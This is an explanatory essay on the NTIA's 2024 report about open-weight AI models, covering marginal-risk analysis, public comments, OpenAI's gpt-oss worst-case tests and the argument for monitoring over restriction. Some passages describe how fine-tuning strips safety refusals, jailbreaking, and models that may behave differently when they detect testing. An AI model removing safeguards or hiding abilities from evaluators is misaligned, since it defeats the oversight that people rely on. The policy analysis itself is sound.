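# The NTIA's 2024 recommendation to monitor the risks of open-weight AI models before restricting them

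## What the report was and why it was written

On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report to President Joe Biden. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. The developer of a large AI model can make it open-weight by letting the public download the weights, or closed-weight by keeping them private and offering access only through an app or a programming interface (API). The NTIA had to advise on whether the government should continue to leave that choice to developers.

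The NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes deal with broadband access and radio spectrum. Its report was non-binding advice.

The NTIA advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and to start monitoring them closely. It found that the evidence available in mid-2024 was too thin to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It therefore proposed a standing programme in which the government would collect evidence about the capabilities, risks and benefits of open and closed models and compare that evidence with thresholds set for each risk. If the risks came to outweigh the benefits substantially, the government would restrict access to weights or take some other measure. Meanwhile, it would keep encouraging innovation with open models. The headline of the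 NTIA's press release, "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", mentioned the support for open models but not the monitoring (NTIA, 2024).

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to calculate its output from the text it is given. Training adjusts these weights over a very large number of examples. After training, anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that wants to stay in control keeps the file on its own servers, so that users can send requests and receive answers without getting access to the weights.

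If the developer publishes the weights instead, other people can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and people use it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to a language that the developer neglected. It can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a user who has the weights can train them to stop refusing. The NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, without spoiling its performance on other tasks.

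Fine-tuning can add abilities to a model as well as remove its refusals. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the NTIA the example of Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that when a model's weights are public, its developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

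Users can also get around a closed model's refusals, either with prompts that bypass them (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning the model, which some developers sell as a service through their APIs. But the developer of a closed model can filter what users send, add safety examples to users' fine-tuning data, and fix weaknesses once they are found. The NTIA judged that these countermeasures do not work reliably on open-weight models.

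Publishing the weights also prevents the developer from seeing what users do with the model, because they run it on their own machines or on rented ones. This privacy is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or a bank, which can use the model without sending its records to another company, but it protects criminals equally well. OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing two of its closed models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware and never come into contact with the company.

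Finally, a developer cannot take a release back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. But GitHub, the software-hosting company, pointed out that most things posted on the internet stay obscure unless a large platform helps people find them, so platforms do have some influence over how far a model spreads. The NTIA added that a model's size matters too, because people are more likely to run large and heavily used models in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands.

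The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) mentioned two lines of research that might one day reduce the problem: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that are very hard to fine-tune for certain harmful tasks. A developer would have to build in either protection before release. MIRI thought that without such methods there is probably no way to regain control of a released model. A government restriction therefore has most of its effect before a model is released.

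The NTIA named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the organisations publishing weights at the time, and said that they did not always release their most advanced models. It named no Chinese company, but it did discuss China as a recipient of open weights. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train models of similar quality.

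### The executive order

The NTIA wrote the report because President Biden had ordered it in Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". He signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, then Gina Raimondo, to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about AI models with widely available weights, and then to report to the President on the models' benefits, risks and implications, with recommendations for policy and regulation. She was to act through the head of the NTIA, then Alan Davidson, and in consultation with the Secretary of State.

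The instruction covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. The NTIA reprinted the definition. Such a model

- has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw material, for instance by predicting the next word, without people labelling it first);
- contains at least tens of billions of parameters, a term that here means much the same as weights;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
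- performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order lists three examples of such tasks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

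Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. For example, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse. This seems right, because users can easily remove refusals from an open-weight model.

The size requirement is harder to defend. The NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as out of scope, but conceded that many capable open-weight models were smaller. Evo has 7 billion parameters, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, had 3 billion. People were already using small image models like it to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The NTIA discussed these harms anyway, because omitting them would have meant ignoring some of the best-documented damage from open-weight models.

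Of the order's three examples, the NTIA analysed weapons and cyberattacks but largely set aside the third, loss of human control. In an endnote, it called this risk "as-yet speculative", observed that AI agents at the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and said it could not yet discuss the matter in any depth.

### The consultation

The NTIA requested public comment on 26 February 2024 in the Federal Register notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with a deadline of 27 March. Its questions came under nine headings. Some were about definitions, such as whether weights become "widely available" when 10,000 organisations have them, when a million do, or only when they are openly published. The NTIA also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights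 after release, what hosting sites should be responsible for, and whether the amount of computation used in training is a good guide to risk in the long term.

The NTIA received 332 written comments and held two public events with policy and technology experts. It says it based the report largely on this input.

#### Commenters who favoured openness

Meta (2024), which had the most to lose from a restriction, argued that restricting open weights would harm American interests. Other countries already had strong competitors, it said, so if the government stopped US companies from publishing weights, foreign models would fill the gap, with no guarantee that they would reflect American values. Meta also disputed that keeping weights secret makes models much safer. It argued that closed models get leaked or stolen, and then only the original developer knows enough to limit the damage. It cited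 as a precedent the export controls that the US government placed on encryption in early web browsers and later largely rolled back.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, drew the same lesson from encryption. It predicted that restricting open models would fail to deal with the risks and would slow innovation and reduce competition. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further than most and wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models yet built.

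The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption is mainly a means of protection, while people disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from open weights.

Meta's submission was more moderate than its opening pages suggest. It said that not every model should be open, and that Meta had held back Audiobox, an audio generator, from general release because people could use it to impersonate others' voices. It also asked the NTIA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on common tests that would make it possible to set standard risk thresholds. This was close to what the NTIA eventually recommended.

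#### Commenters who favoured limits

MIRI works on the danger that people will lose control of AI systems smarter than themselves. It thought that the models of early 2024 were probably not catastrophic, but it wanted to set a precedent for later ones that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

MIRI's argument for this rule starts from the limits of testing. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing it afterwards can't rule out a dangerous ability either, because a test shows only what the testers managed to draw out. People also keep finding ways to get more from a finished model, through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning, or software that lets the model use tools. A model that passed every test on the day of release may therefore become dangerous a year later, when its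 weights have already spread widely. MIRI did accept that closing models has a drawback. Outside researchers need access to weights to study how models work and how to make them safer, and MIRI counted this as a reason for making current models more open.

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends that the government get better at forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive, and that it keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA's advice includes the first recommendation in the form of monitoring, but keeps the second only as an option for later.

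#### Between the two

OpenAI sold access to closed models, so it too had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it did not ask the government to restrict its open-weight competitors. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create should assess them for catastrophic risk before any release, open or closed, and reduce the risk if it was high. It thought that cheaper models posed little danger and that the expense of testing them would discourage small developers. Developers testing a model for open release, it said, should include the changes a malicious user might make, such as fine-tuning. OpenAI also expected the most advanced capabilities of the time to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company decided, so it urged the government to invest in defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

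### What the commenters disagreed about

The disagreement was partly about the facts and partly about what to do while evidence is missing. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. OpenAI wrote that there was not yet sufficient evidence about catastrophic risks, and MIRI wrote that current systems probably did not pose them. GitHub wanted evidence of harm before the government restricts anything, while MIRI wanted evidence of safety before a developer releases anything, arguing that a mistaken release is permanent but a government can lift a mistaken restriction.

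The NTIA sided with GitHub on that question for the time being. But because of MIRI's point about permanence, it also asked for warning signs that would show up before a dangerous model was public.

There was wider agreement about how to measure the risk. Companies such as Microsoft, civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the US Chamber of Commerce urged the NTIA to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risk already posed by closed models, other technology and previously published models. The NTIA based its analysis on this idea.

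## How the report measured the risk of open weights

The NTIA assessed the risk that open weights add. It was considering rules for open-weight models in particular, and it did not want those rules to be stricter than the rules for other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. A risk that closed models pose to the same degree may be a reason to regulate AI models in general, but it is no reason to single out the open ones.

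### The three conditions

The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are public than when its developer keeps them private.
2. The risk is greater with dual-use foundation models than with technology other than AI, such as search engines, and greater than with AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
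3. The risk comes from models that developers will publish in future, over and above the models they have already published.

The same conditions applied to benefits.

The third condition follows from the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. Restrictions work best on future models, so the government needs to know how much risk those models would add. The NTIA said this condition matters mainly for decisions about restricting weights. For other measures, such as controls on laboratory materials, the harm people can do with existing models also matters.

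The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another, equally unsafe one. But this warning is not one of the conditions. Under the third condition, a model that adds nothing to the existing danger has no marginal risk, however dangerous it is.

The conditions are also hard to apply in advance. Most research in 2024 dealt with models that were already public. Such research can establish a baseline, but it can't measure what a future release would add.

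### Where the idea came from

The agency took the idea of marginal risk from recent academic work. On 27 February 2024, a day after the NTIA opened its consultation, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which set out a method for assessing the marginal risk of deliberate misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by several of the same people. The brief compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, roughly as the NTIA's first two conditions do.

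Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. But some people who worried about open models also supported the method. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted the government to prepare export controls in case they became necessary, cited the paper approvingly in its comment to the NTIA.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst first specifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The team checked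 seven earlier analyses of misuse against these six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. It said that the incomplete analyses could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk to society, though it did not call them wrong.

The paper's steps start from a world without open models, although its authors allow for other baselines. The NTIA's third condition, by contrast, starts from the world as it is, including existing open models.

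### The conditions applied to one example

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Kapoor and colleagues analysed the misuse of such models, and their material can be sorted under the NTIA's three conditions.

The first comparison is with a closed model of the same ability. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a user. But companies routinely look for vulnerabilities in their own software so they can fix them, and the developer may be unable to tell whether a request to find one comes from an attacker or a defender. This reduces the advantage of closed weights but doesn't remove it.

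The second comparison is with existing tools. Attackers have long used fuzzers, which feed software unexpected input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences. If the model finds only flaws that these tools or a small AI model would have found, it fails the second condition.

For the third condition, the analyst would give the new model and the best published models the same tests and count only the difference between their results.

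In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this area to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair vulnerabilities. But their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An analyst would have to recheck both assumptions for each new generation of models.

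### What the NTIA found in 2024

#### Biological and chemical weapons

The NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on weapons tasks compared with information on the internet. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. If the statement was correct, the second condition was not met, and open weights added nothing to this danger at the time.

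The report gave the statement little support. The endnote mentions only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. It cites no study that looked for uplift and found none. Earlier on the same page, the NTIA wrote that it remained unclear how the weapons-related information from open models compared with what people could find elsewhere.

Two studies of biological threats from early 2024 offered better evidence. Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a red-team study, in which participants play the part of attackers. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published the other. Both compared access to a language model with access to the internet. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither found that the models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. The NTIA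 did cite the RAND study elsewhere, partly to warn that earlier evaluations might not cover all open models, or closed models whose weights someone might publish later.

These two results bear on the second condition because if a model is no better than the internet, publishing its weights can hardly make it better. They don't show whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. They also apply only to the models of that time, and only to information. A trial reported in 2026 instead tested what novices could do in a laboratory.

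Information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon. The NTIA pointed out that someone still has to produce the pathogen, toxin or chemical, which takes expertise and equipment. Materials can be hard to obtain, and the weapons are illegal. The agency was more concerned about future models, especially any that are trained on confidential weapons-related data or have much better multi-step reasoning.

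The agency also distinguished language models, which mostly pass on existing information, from biological design tools, which can create new information, for example by designing organisms. Design tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear, but the agency thought sufficiently capable tools deserved attention at any size.

#### Cyberattack

The NTIA reached no firm conclusion about cyberattacks. It expected the marginal risk to vary with the kind of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It thought open models might help attackers most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people in the near term. For this view it relied on the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected that AI would, for the time being, help only already capable attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

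The report cited some evidence of real misuse. The security company CrowdStrike had reported that criminals were using Meta's Llama 2. The NTIA wrote in its main text that the model "may have helped" attackers download employees' login details, but stated more firmly in an endnote that it had already helped them design tools for this purpose. The report also cited experiments in which AI agents hacked websites on their own, but these used closed models, so they were evidence of what open models might do later.

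However, attackers had been getting easier access to tools for years without language models, and some might see no need to change their methods. Defenders also benefited from open weights, partly because they could use the models on sensitive data.

#### Use by rival states

According to the NTIA, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including what it called countries of concern. The agency said developers in those countries could build on American weights and spend the savings on products, staff or military applications such as target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms.

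Releasing model weights openly could weaken US export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant to make it harder for certain countries to train powerful models, but a country that downloads a finished model avoids much of the cost of training.

But the NTIA did not know how much open weights contributed to military research as a whole, or how many countries would prefer them to their own models. It noted that the state-backed hackers reported by OpenAI had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may not depend on open ones. Open weights also had a geopolitical benefit to set against the risk. If American models were freely available, other countries might adopt them instead of a competitor's, which would give the United States more influence over international standards.

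#### Sexual images

The evidence was much clearer for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Making a realistic fake of a real person used to take a lot of skill and time with photo-editing software. With an open image generator, a user needs only a set of pictures of the victim to fine-tune the model, and can then produce any number of images at little or no cost. The developer of a closed model can block such requests more easily.

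Some of the abuse involved closed models, which produced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread widely in early 2024. The abuse also predated open models. Kapoor and colleagues described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had used earlier machine-learning methods to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They still found that open models posed considerable marginal risk, because non-experts could now make sexual images of particular people much more easily.

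The NTIA agreed that open models had increased the risk compared with closed models and older technology. It attributed this to the speed and volume of production, which could overwhelm police and online platforms' moderators. It was less certain about political deepfakes (fake recordings of politicians) because people could already make those with closed models.

### The harm that fell outside the definition

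The clearest existing harm from open weights came largely from models below the 10-billion-parameter limit. In July 2024, the NTIA knew of no open-weight image generator above that size.

This gap also affects the test, because the second condition requires a dual-use foundation model to be more dangerous than the smaller models outside the definition. If a small model already produces convincing abusive images, a large one that does it equally well adds no marginal risk. The third condition has the same effect, because the small models are already public. The NTIA compared open models only with closed ones and with older technology when it concluded that the marginal risk had increased. If it had applied all three conditions in full, it would probably have found no marginal risk in its best-documented case of harm.

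The NTIA recognised part of the difficulty. It warned that a restriction with a badly chosen scope could miss important risks, such as these images. But a lower size limit would not have solved the problem. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that many image generators can run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. They thought it more practical to act against versions made specifically to produce such images, and against the distribution of the images.

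A model's size is also an unreliable guide to its ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, yet only the older model was large enough to meet the definition. The NTIA thought developers might keep fitting more ability into smaller models.

### The rising baseline

Under the third condition, each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release appearing to cause it.

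Let R₀ be the risk before anyone has published a capable model, and Rₙ the risk after the nth release. The third condition measures only the increase from the latest release, Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. The public is exposed to the sum of all the increases, Rₙ − R₀.

Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point, and testers can't detect a change of less than one point. Each release will then seem to add no risk, but after twenty releases the attacker's chance of success will have risen by ten points.

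Competition makes this more likely. A developer can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model, and the rival can later do the same. The NTIA was aware of part of the problem, since it warned about equally unsafe models, but the warning includes no way to decide when the total risk has become too large.

There is still a good argument for the third condition. Once a dangerous model is public, banning an equally capable one achieves little, because criminals can use the first. The ban would also deprive researchers and businesses of the second model's benefits. If the first model came from abroad, the ban would burden American developers while hardly reducing the danger.

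This argument works when the two models are equal. In practice, models are often called equal because tests found no difference between them. The new model may still be slightly more capable, cheaper to run, or easier to fine-tune. The argument also implies that a restriction would have been most useful before the first dangerous model came out, and a regulator who looks only at the latest increase in risk may miss that moment.

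A regulator could reduce the problem by adding a comparison with a fixed baseline. The baseline could be a world without open models, as in the steps Kapoor and colleagues proposed, or a level of dangerous ability that does not change when developers publish new models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both a fixed level and a moving baseline in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company assessed whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, a threshold in its own safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, a question close to the NTIA's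 third condition.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Developers of recent open models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI team thought this inadequate because an attacker can alter a model after downloading it. The team therefore trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and others to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

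The team compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models performed about equally on average across four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio. The altered model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach High in either field.

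The comparison included three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, although a year earlier the NTIA had mainly discussed China as a user of American weights. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, though often by a small margin. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests. It was indistinguishable from all three models on one of the other tests and clearly better on another, which covered troubleshooting. When the team tested gpt-oss as published and without web browsing, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests.

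Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models, though they accepted that it might add a small amount of new biological capability. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Two features of the design affect this conclusion in opposite directions. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them, and gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than measured. For o3, the team used a version without refusals, which ordinary users could not get, as an upper limit on what an attacker might obtain by getting round the model's safeguards. A real attacker might obtain less, in which case publishing gpt-oss added more, compared with closed models, than the results suggest.

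OpenAI was also assessing its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the work. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous tasks, and high scores on them may not predict success in a laboratory.

The baseline changed during the tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was complete, so the team could not include them. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could count the small risk gpt-oss added as part of the baseline. The High threshold does not change when a competitor publishes a model. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed models, as High in biology.

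## Why the report chose monitoring over restriction or promotion

The NTIA found clear evidence of added harm only for sexual images. It then considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, keep evaluating models while building the capacity to respond, or accept openness and perhaps promote it. The agency described the advantages and drawbacks of each option but did not estimate how large they were.

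### The three options

#### Restricting weights

The government could ban developers from publishing the weights of certain models, control the export of weights, or license the companies that get access to them. It could require a staged release, in which a developer gives access to more and more people while watching for problems. It could also set up a structured access scheme, with rules about who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product.

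The NTIA saw the main benefit of restriction as keeping dangerous models from people who would alter them to do harm. Withholding models trained on biological data, for example, might make it harder to design a biological weapon. Restricting the most advanced models might also keep rival states from using them as a base for their own research.

Restricting open weights would make it harder for outside researchers to examine advanced models, which would slow work on safety and bias. Investment and skilled people might move to countries with looser rules, and the United States would then have less influence over how weights spread. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. The NTIA thought narrow restrictions would do less harm than broad ones.

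#### Monitoring

To monitor the risks, officials would need information about closed models as well as open ones. They would test models and collect information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors. They would also track how the models affect the economy and society, so the government would need social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers.

The NTIA expected monitoring to give the government time to hire staff and build infrastructure. Officials could then target specific risks, while researchers and businesses went on using open models. But monitoring would be expensive. Companies would have to report to the government, which would burden small ones most and could expose trade secrets. If officials did the work badly, the government might spend a lot of money without reducing the risk much. Developers could also keep publishing weights in the meantime, so monitoring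 shared some of the dangers of doing nothing, such as helping rival states with their research.

#### Accepting or promoting openness

The government could leave the matter to the market, as it has often done with new technologies, and rely on companies and researchers to find and reduce the risks. Or it could support open models through subsidies, purchasing rules or favourable regulation.

Promoting open-weight models would burden developers least. The NTIA thought it might give small businesses better access to AI and help academics recover some of the role in AI research they had lost to companies. But the government would understand the emerging risks less well and be less prepared for them. If a model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone could use it, "from foreign nations to amateur technologists", and the government might have to pay for the extra defences.

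The agency recommended monitoring but drew on both alternatives. It left open the option of restricting models later, and it suggested subsidies for open models and praised the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers computing power and other resources. The options therefore differ mainly in how they treat a new model while the government is still uncertain about it, and the NTIA's recommendation lets the developer publish it during that time.

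### The argument for monitoring

The NTIA's reasons are spread over several chapters, but together they make an argument with four premises:

1. The evidence does not show that a restriction is warranted.
2. A ban would stop much of the research that could supply the evidence.
3. Developers in other countries would publish similar models anyway.
4. If the government builds up its capacity now, it can still restrict weights later.

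#### Is the evidence insufficient?

The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. The second half means little, because hardly any evidence could show that a restriction will never be appropriate. A lack of evidence also doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. MIRI agreed in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that nobody had a rigorous way to weigh the costs and benefits of publishing weights, but it thought this was a reason to hold back releases.

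One reply is that people know much more about the benefits of open models than about the risks. On the day the report came out, MeriTalk quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying there was "much clearer evidence" of benefits to transparency, security, innovation and competition than of new risks. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before restricting models over common, moderate harms, which can be observed as they occur. It is less convincing for rare catastrophes, because there will be no record of them until the first one happens.

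The NTIA also wrote that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if people could perfectly predict how well future models will perform. This counts against its own plan because, if it is right, officials might learn a great deal from years of monitoring about what models can do and still be unsure how much harm would follow.

#### Would a ban stop the research?

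The NTIA argued that banning some or all open weights would make it harder to gather evidence just when the government needed it. It said that outsiders need the weights for most useful testing, though the weights alone are not enough for a thorough examination. Some effects also appear only when many people use a model in their own ways.

But researchers can have access to weights that aren't public. MIRI proposed that the government fund limited access to the internals of powerful models, perhaps through the NAIRR. The NTIA itself had described schemes that give weights only to vetted researchers. And a ban on new releases wouldn't take away the models that are already public.

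If access is limited, someone has to choose the researchers, and people without connections to a large laboratory may be left out. The NTIA valued open models partly because such people can study them. The weights can also leak, and MIRI warned that they become less secure as more people hold them, citing the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Studying old models is only a partial substitute, because it reveals fairly little about future releases.

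The premise is therefore a fairly strong argument against a broad ban but a much weaker one against staged release or vetted access, which the NTIA also counted as restrictions.

#### Would other countries publish anyway?

The NTIA wrote that if other countries that can build open-weight models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. It concluded that whether restrictions worked would depend largely on international agreement.

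This premise does not fit well with the agency's worry that rival states would use American weights to save time and money. To the extent that the weights gave those states something they lacked, withholding them would have made a difference, at least for a while. A delay can be useful even if the ability eventually spreads, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

The premise has become stronger since then. By August 2025, several Chinese companies had published capable open-weight models, which an American ban would not have removed. But the argument applies only to abilities that foreign developers have or will soon have, so it does not justify publishing a model well ahead of all others.

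#### Can the government still restrict weights later?

The NTIA admitted that the government did not have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. It wanted to build that capacity before deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. Officials would need much of the same expertise to restrict models well, since they would have to decide which models to cover and check that developers complied.

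However, developers will keep publishing model weights while the government hires staff and learns how to monitor them. Nobody can recall published weights, so later restrictions could cover only capabilities that haven't been published yet, and the option to restrict loses some of its value with each more capable release. The government may also fail to build the capacity to monitor, because a later administration or Congress would have to keep funding it.

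The proposal from the Center for AI Policy shows that the government can build capacity while restricting some releases. The NTIA's best answer is its finding that the models of the time gave no uplift on weapons tasks, so the government would probably lose little by leaving releases unrestricted for a year or two. How long this remains true depends on whether models improve faster than the government learns to assess them.

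### Evidence that arrives too late

The most serious objection to monitoring appears in the report itself. The NTIA warned that without better research and monitoring, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after developers had released the models, whether closed or open.

For open-weight models, this would defeat much of the purpose of monitoring. Officials would learn that a model was dangerous after criminals had copies. They could still restrict later models, but an equally dangerous successor would then seem to pose no marginal risk.

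The NTIA answered that closed models usually reach new capabilities first. It expected open models to show similar behaviour and performance within months or years, so officials who test the leading closed models can get a warning while the weights are still private. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) thought that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen this delay, giving the government more time. The NTIA advised the government to encourage audits of closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, and to require them where it had the legal authority. It also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights.

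The warning helps only if testers notice the danger in a closed model and officials act before an open model catches up, and either step can fail.

MIRI said developers would have to answer three questions rigorously before anyone could trust their tests: whether the tests bring out everything the model can do, whether the sample tasks measure the dangerous ability, and whether the abilities on the testers' list cover all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm. MIRI thought that existing tests covered only an extremely small fraction of what models might do. It added that a model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested, and cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model that could detect testing.

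Laboratory tests also miss harms that depend on how people use a model, because, as the NTIA acknowledged, testing cannot anticipate the many uses people will find for it. For example, a tester can establish that a model makes convincing fake videos, but not how many school pupils will use it to make videos of their classmates.

Even when testers find a risk, officials may take too long to act. The NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening once the marginal risks of open weights "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, and it wanted significant evidence before the government restricts access to models. This high standard protects developers from needless bans, but the more evidence officials have to collect, the less time they have left to act on an early warning.

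Evidence that arrives late does less damage under MIRI's rule, because a model stays private while people are unsure about it. But MIRI thought that tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, so applying the rule strictly would keep every powerful model closed until the science of testing improves, perhaps for many years.

For deliberate misuse, MIRI described a test that developers could run. Evaluators would try to get the model to help with dangerous tasks, enhancing it in every feasible way. If they failed, and had good reason to believe they had brought out its full abilities, the model might count as safe. OpenAI later tested gpt-oss in a broadly similar way.

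The NTIA's recommendation to test models before release is partly in line with MIRI's position. But the NTIA asked only that the results be made public as far as possible, and did not propose that a bad result should automatically delay release. Such a rule would have addressed the problem of late evidence more directly, at least for the dangers that testers know how to look for.

### The value of waiting

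Both sides wanted to wait for more information before doing something they might regret. Economists call the value of such a delay quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea for cases such as building on wild land, which the developer cannot later restore. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It arises when the outcome of that action is uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more.

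Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period model. In simplified notation, developing the land now brings a known benefit B in the first period and, in the second, either a gain g with probability p or a loss c with probability 1 − p. Someone who develops now can expect B + pg − (1 − p)c. Someone who waits to learn the second-period outcome will develop only if it is a gain, and can expect pg. Waiting is therefore better when (1 − p)c is greater than B, because the expected loss it avoids is then greater than the benefit it gives up.

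Decision-makers who forget that they could learn something by waiting will undervalue preservation and develop too readily. But Fisher and Hanemann stressed that an irreversible action can still be right. If B is large enough, decision-makers should develop immediately.

#### Which decision is irreversible?

MIRI made this kind of argument without using the economic term. It argued that developers should wait because publishing weights is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and testers can learn more while the weights stay private. The NTIA applied similar reasoning to regulation. It wanted the government to delay a ban, gather evidence and keep the option of restricting weights later.

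The reasoning favors MIRI's case less clearly than it first appears to. A developer cannot recall a model the way a government can repeal a ban, but a ban on open weights might still have lasting costs. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when a company has bought equipment that has only one use. Under a ban, researchers who move abroad may not come back, and businesses that have built their products on foreign models may not switch.

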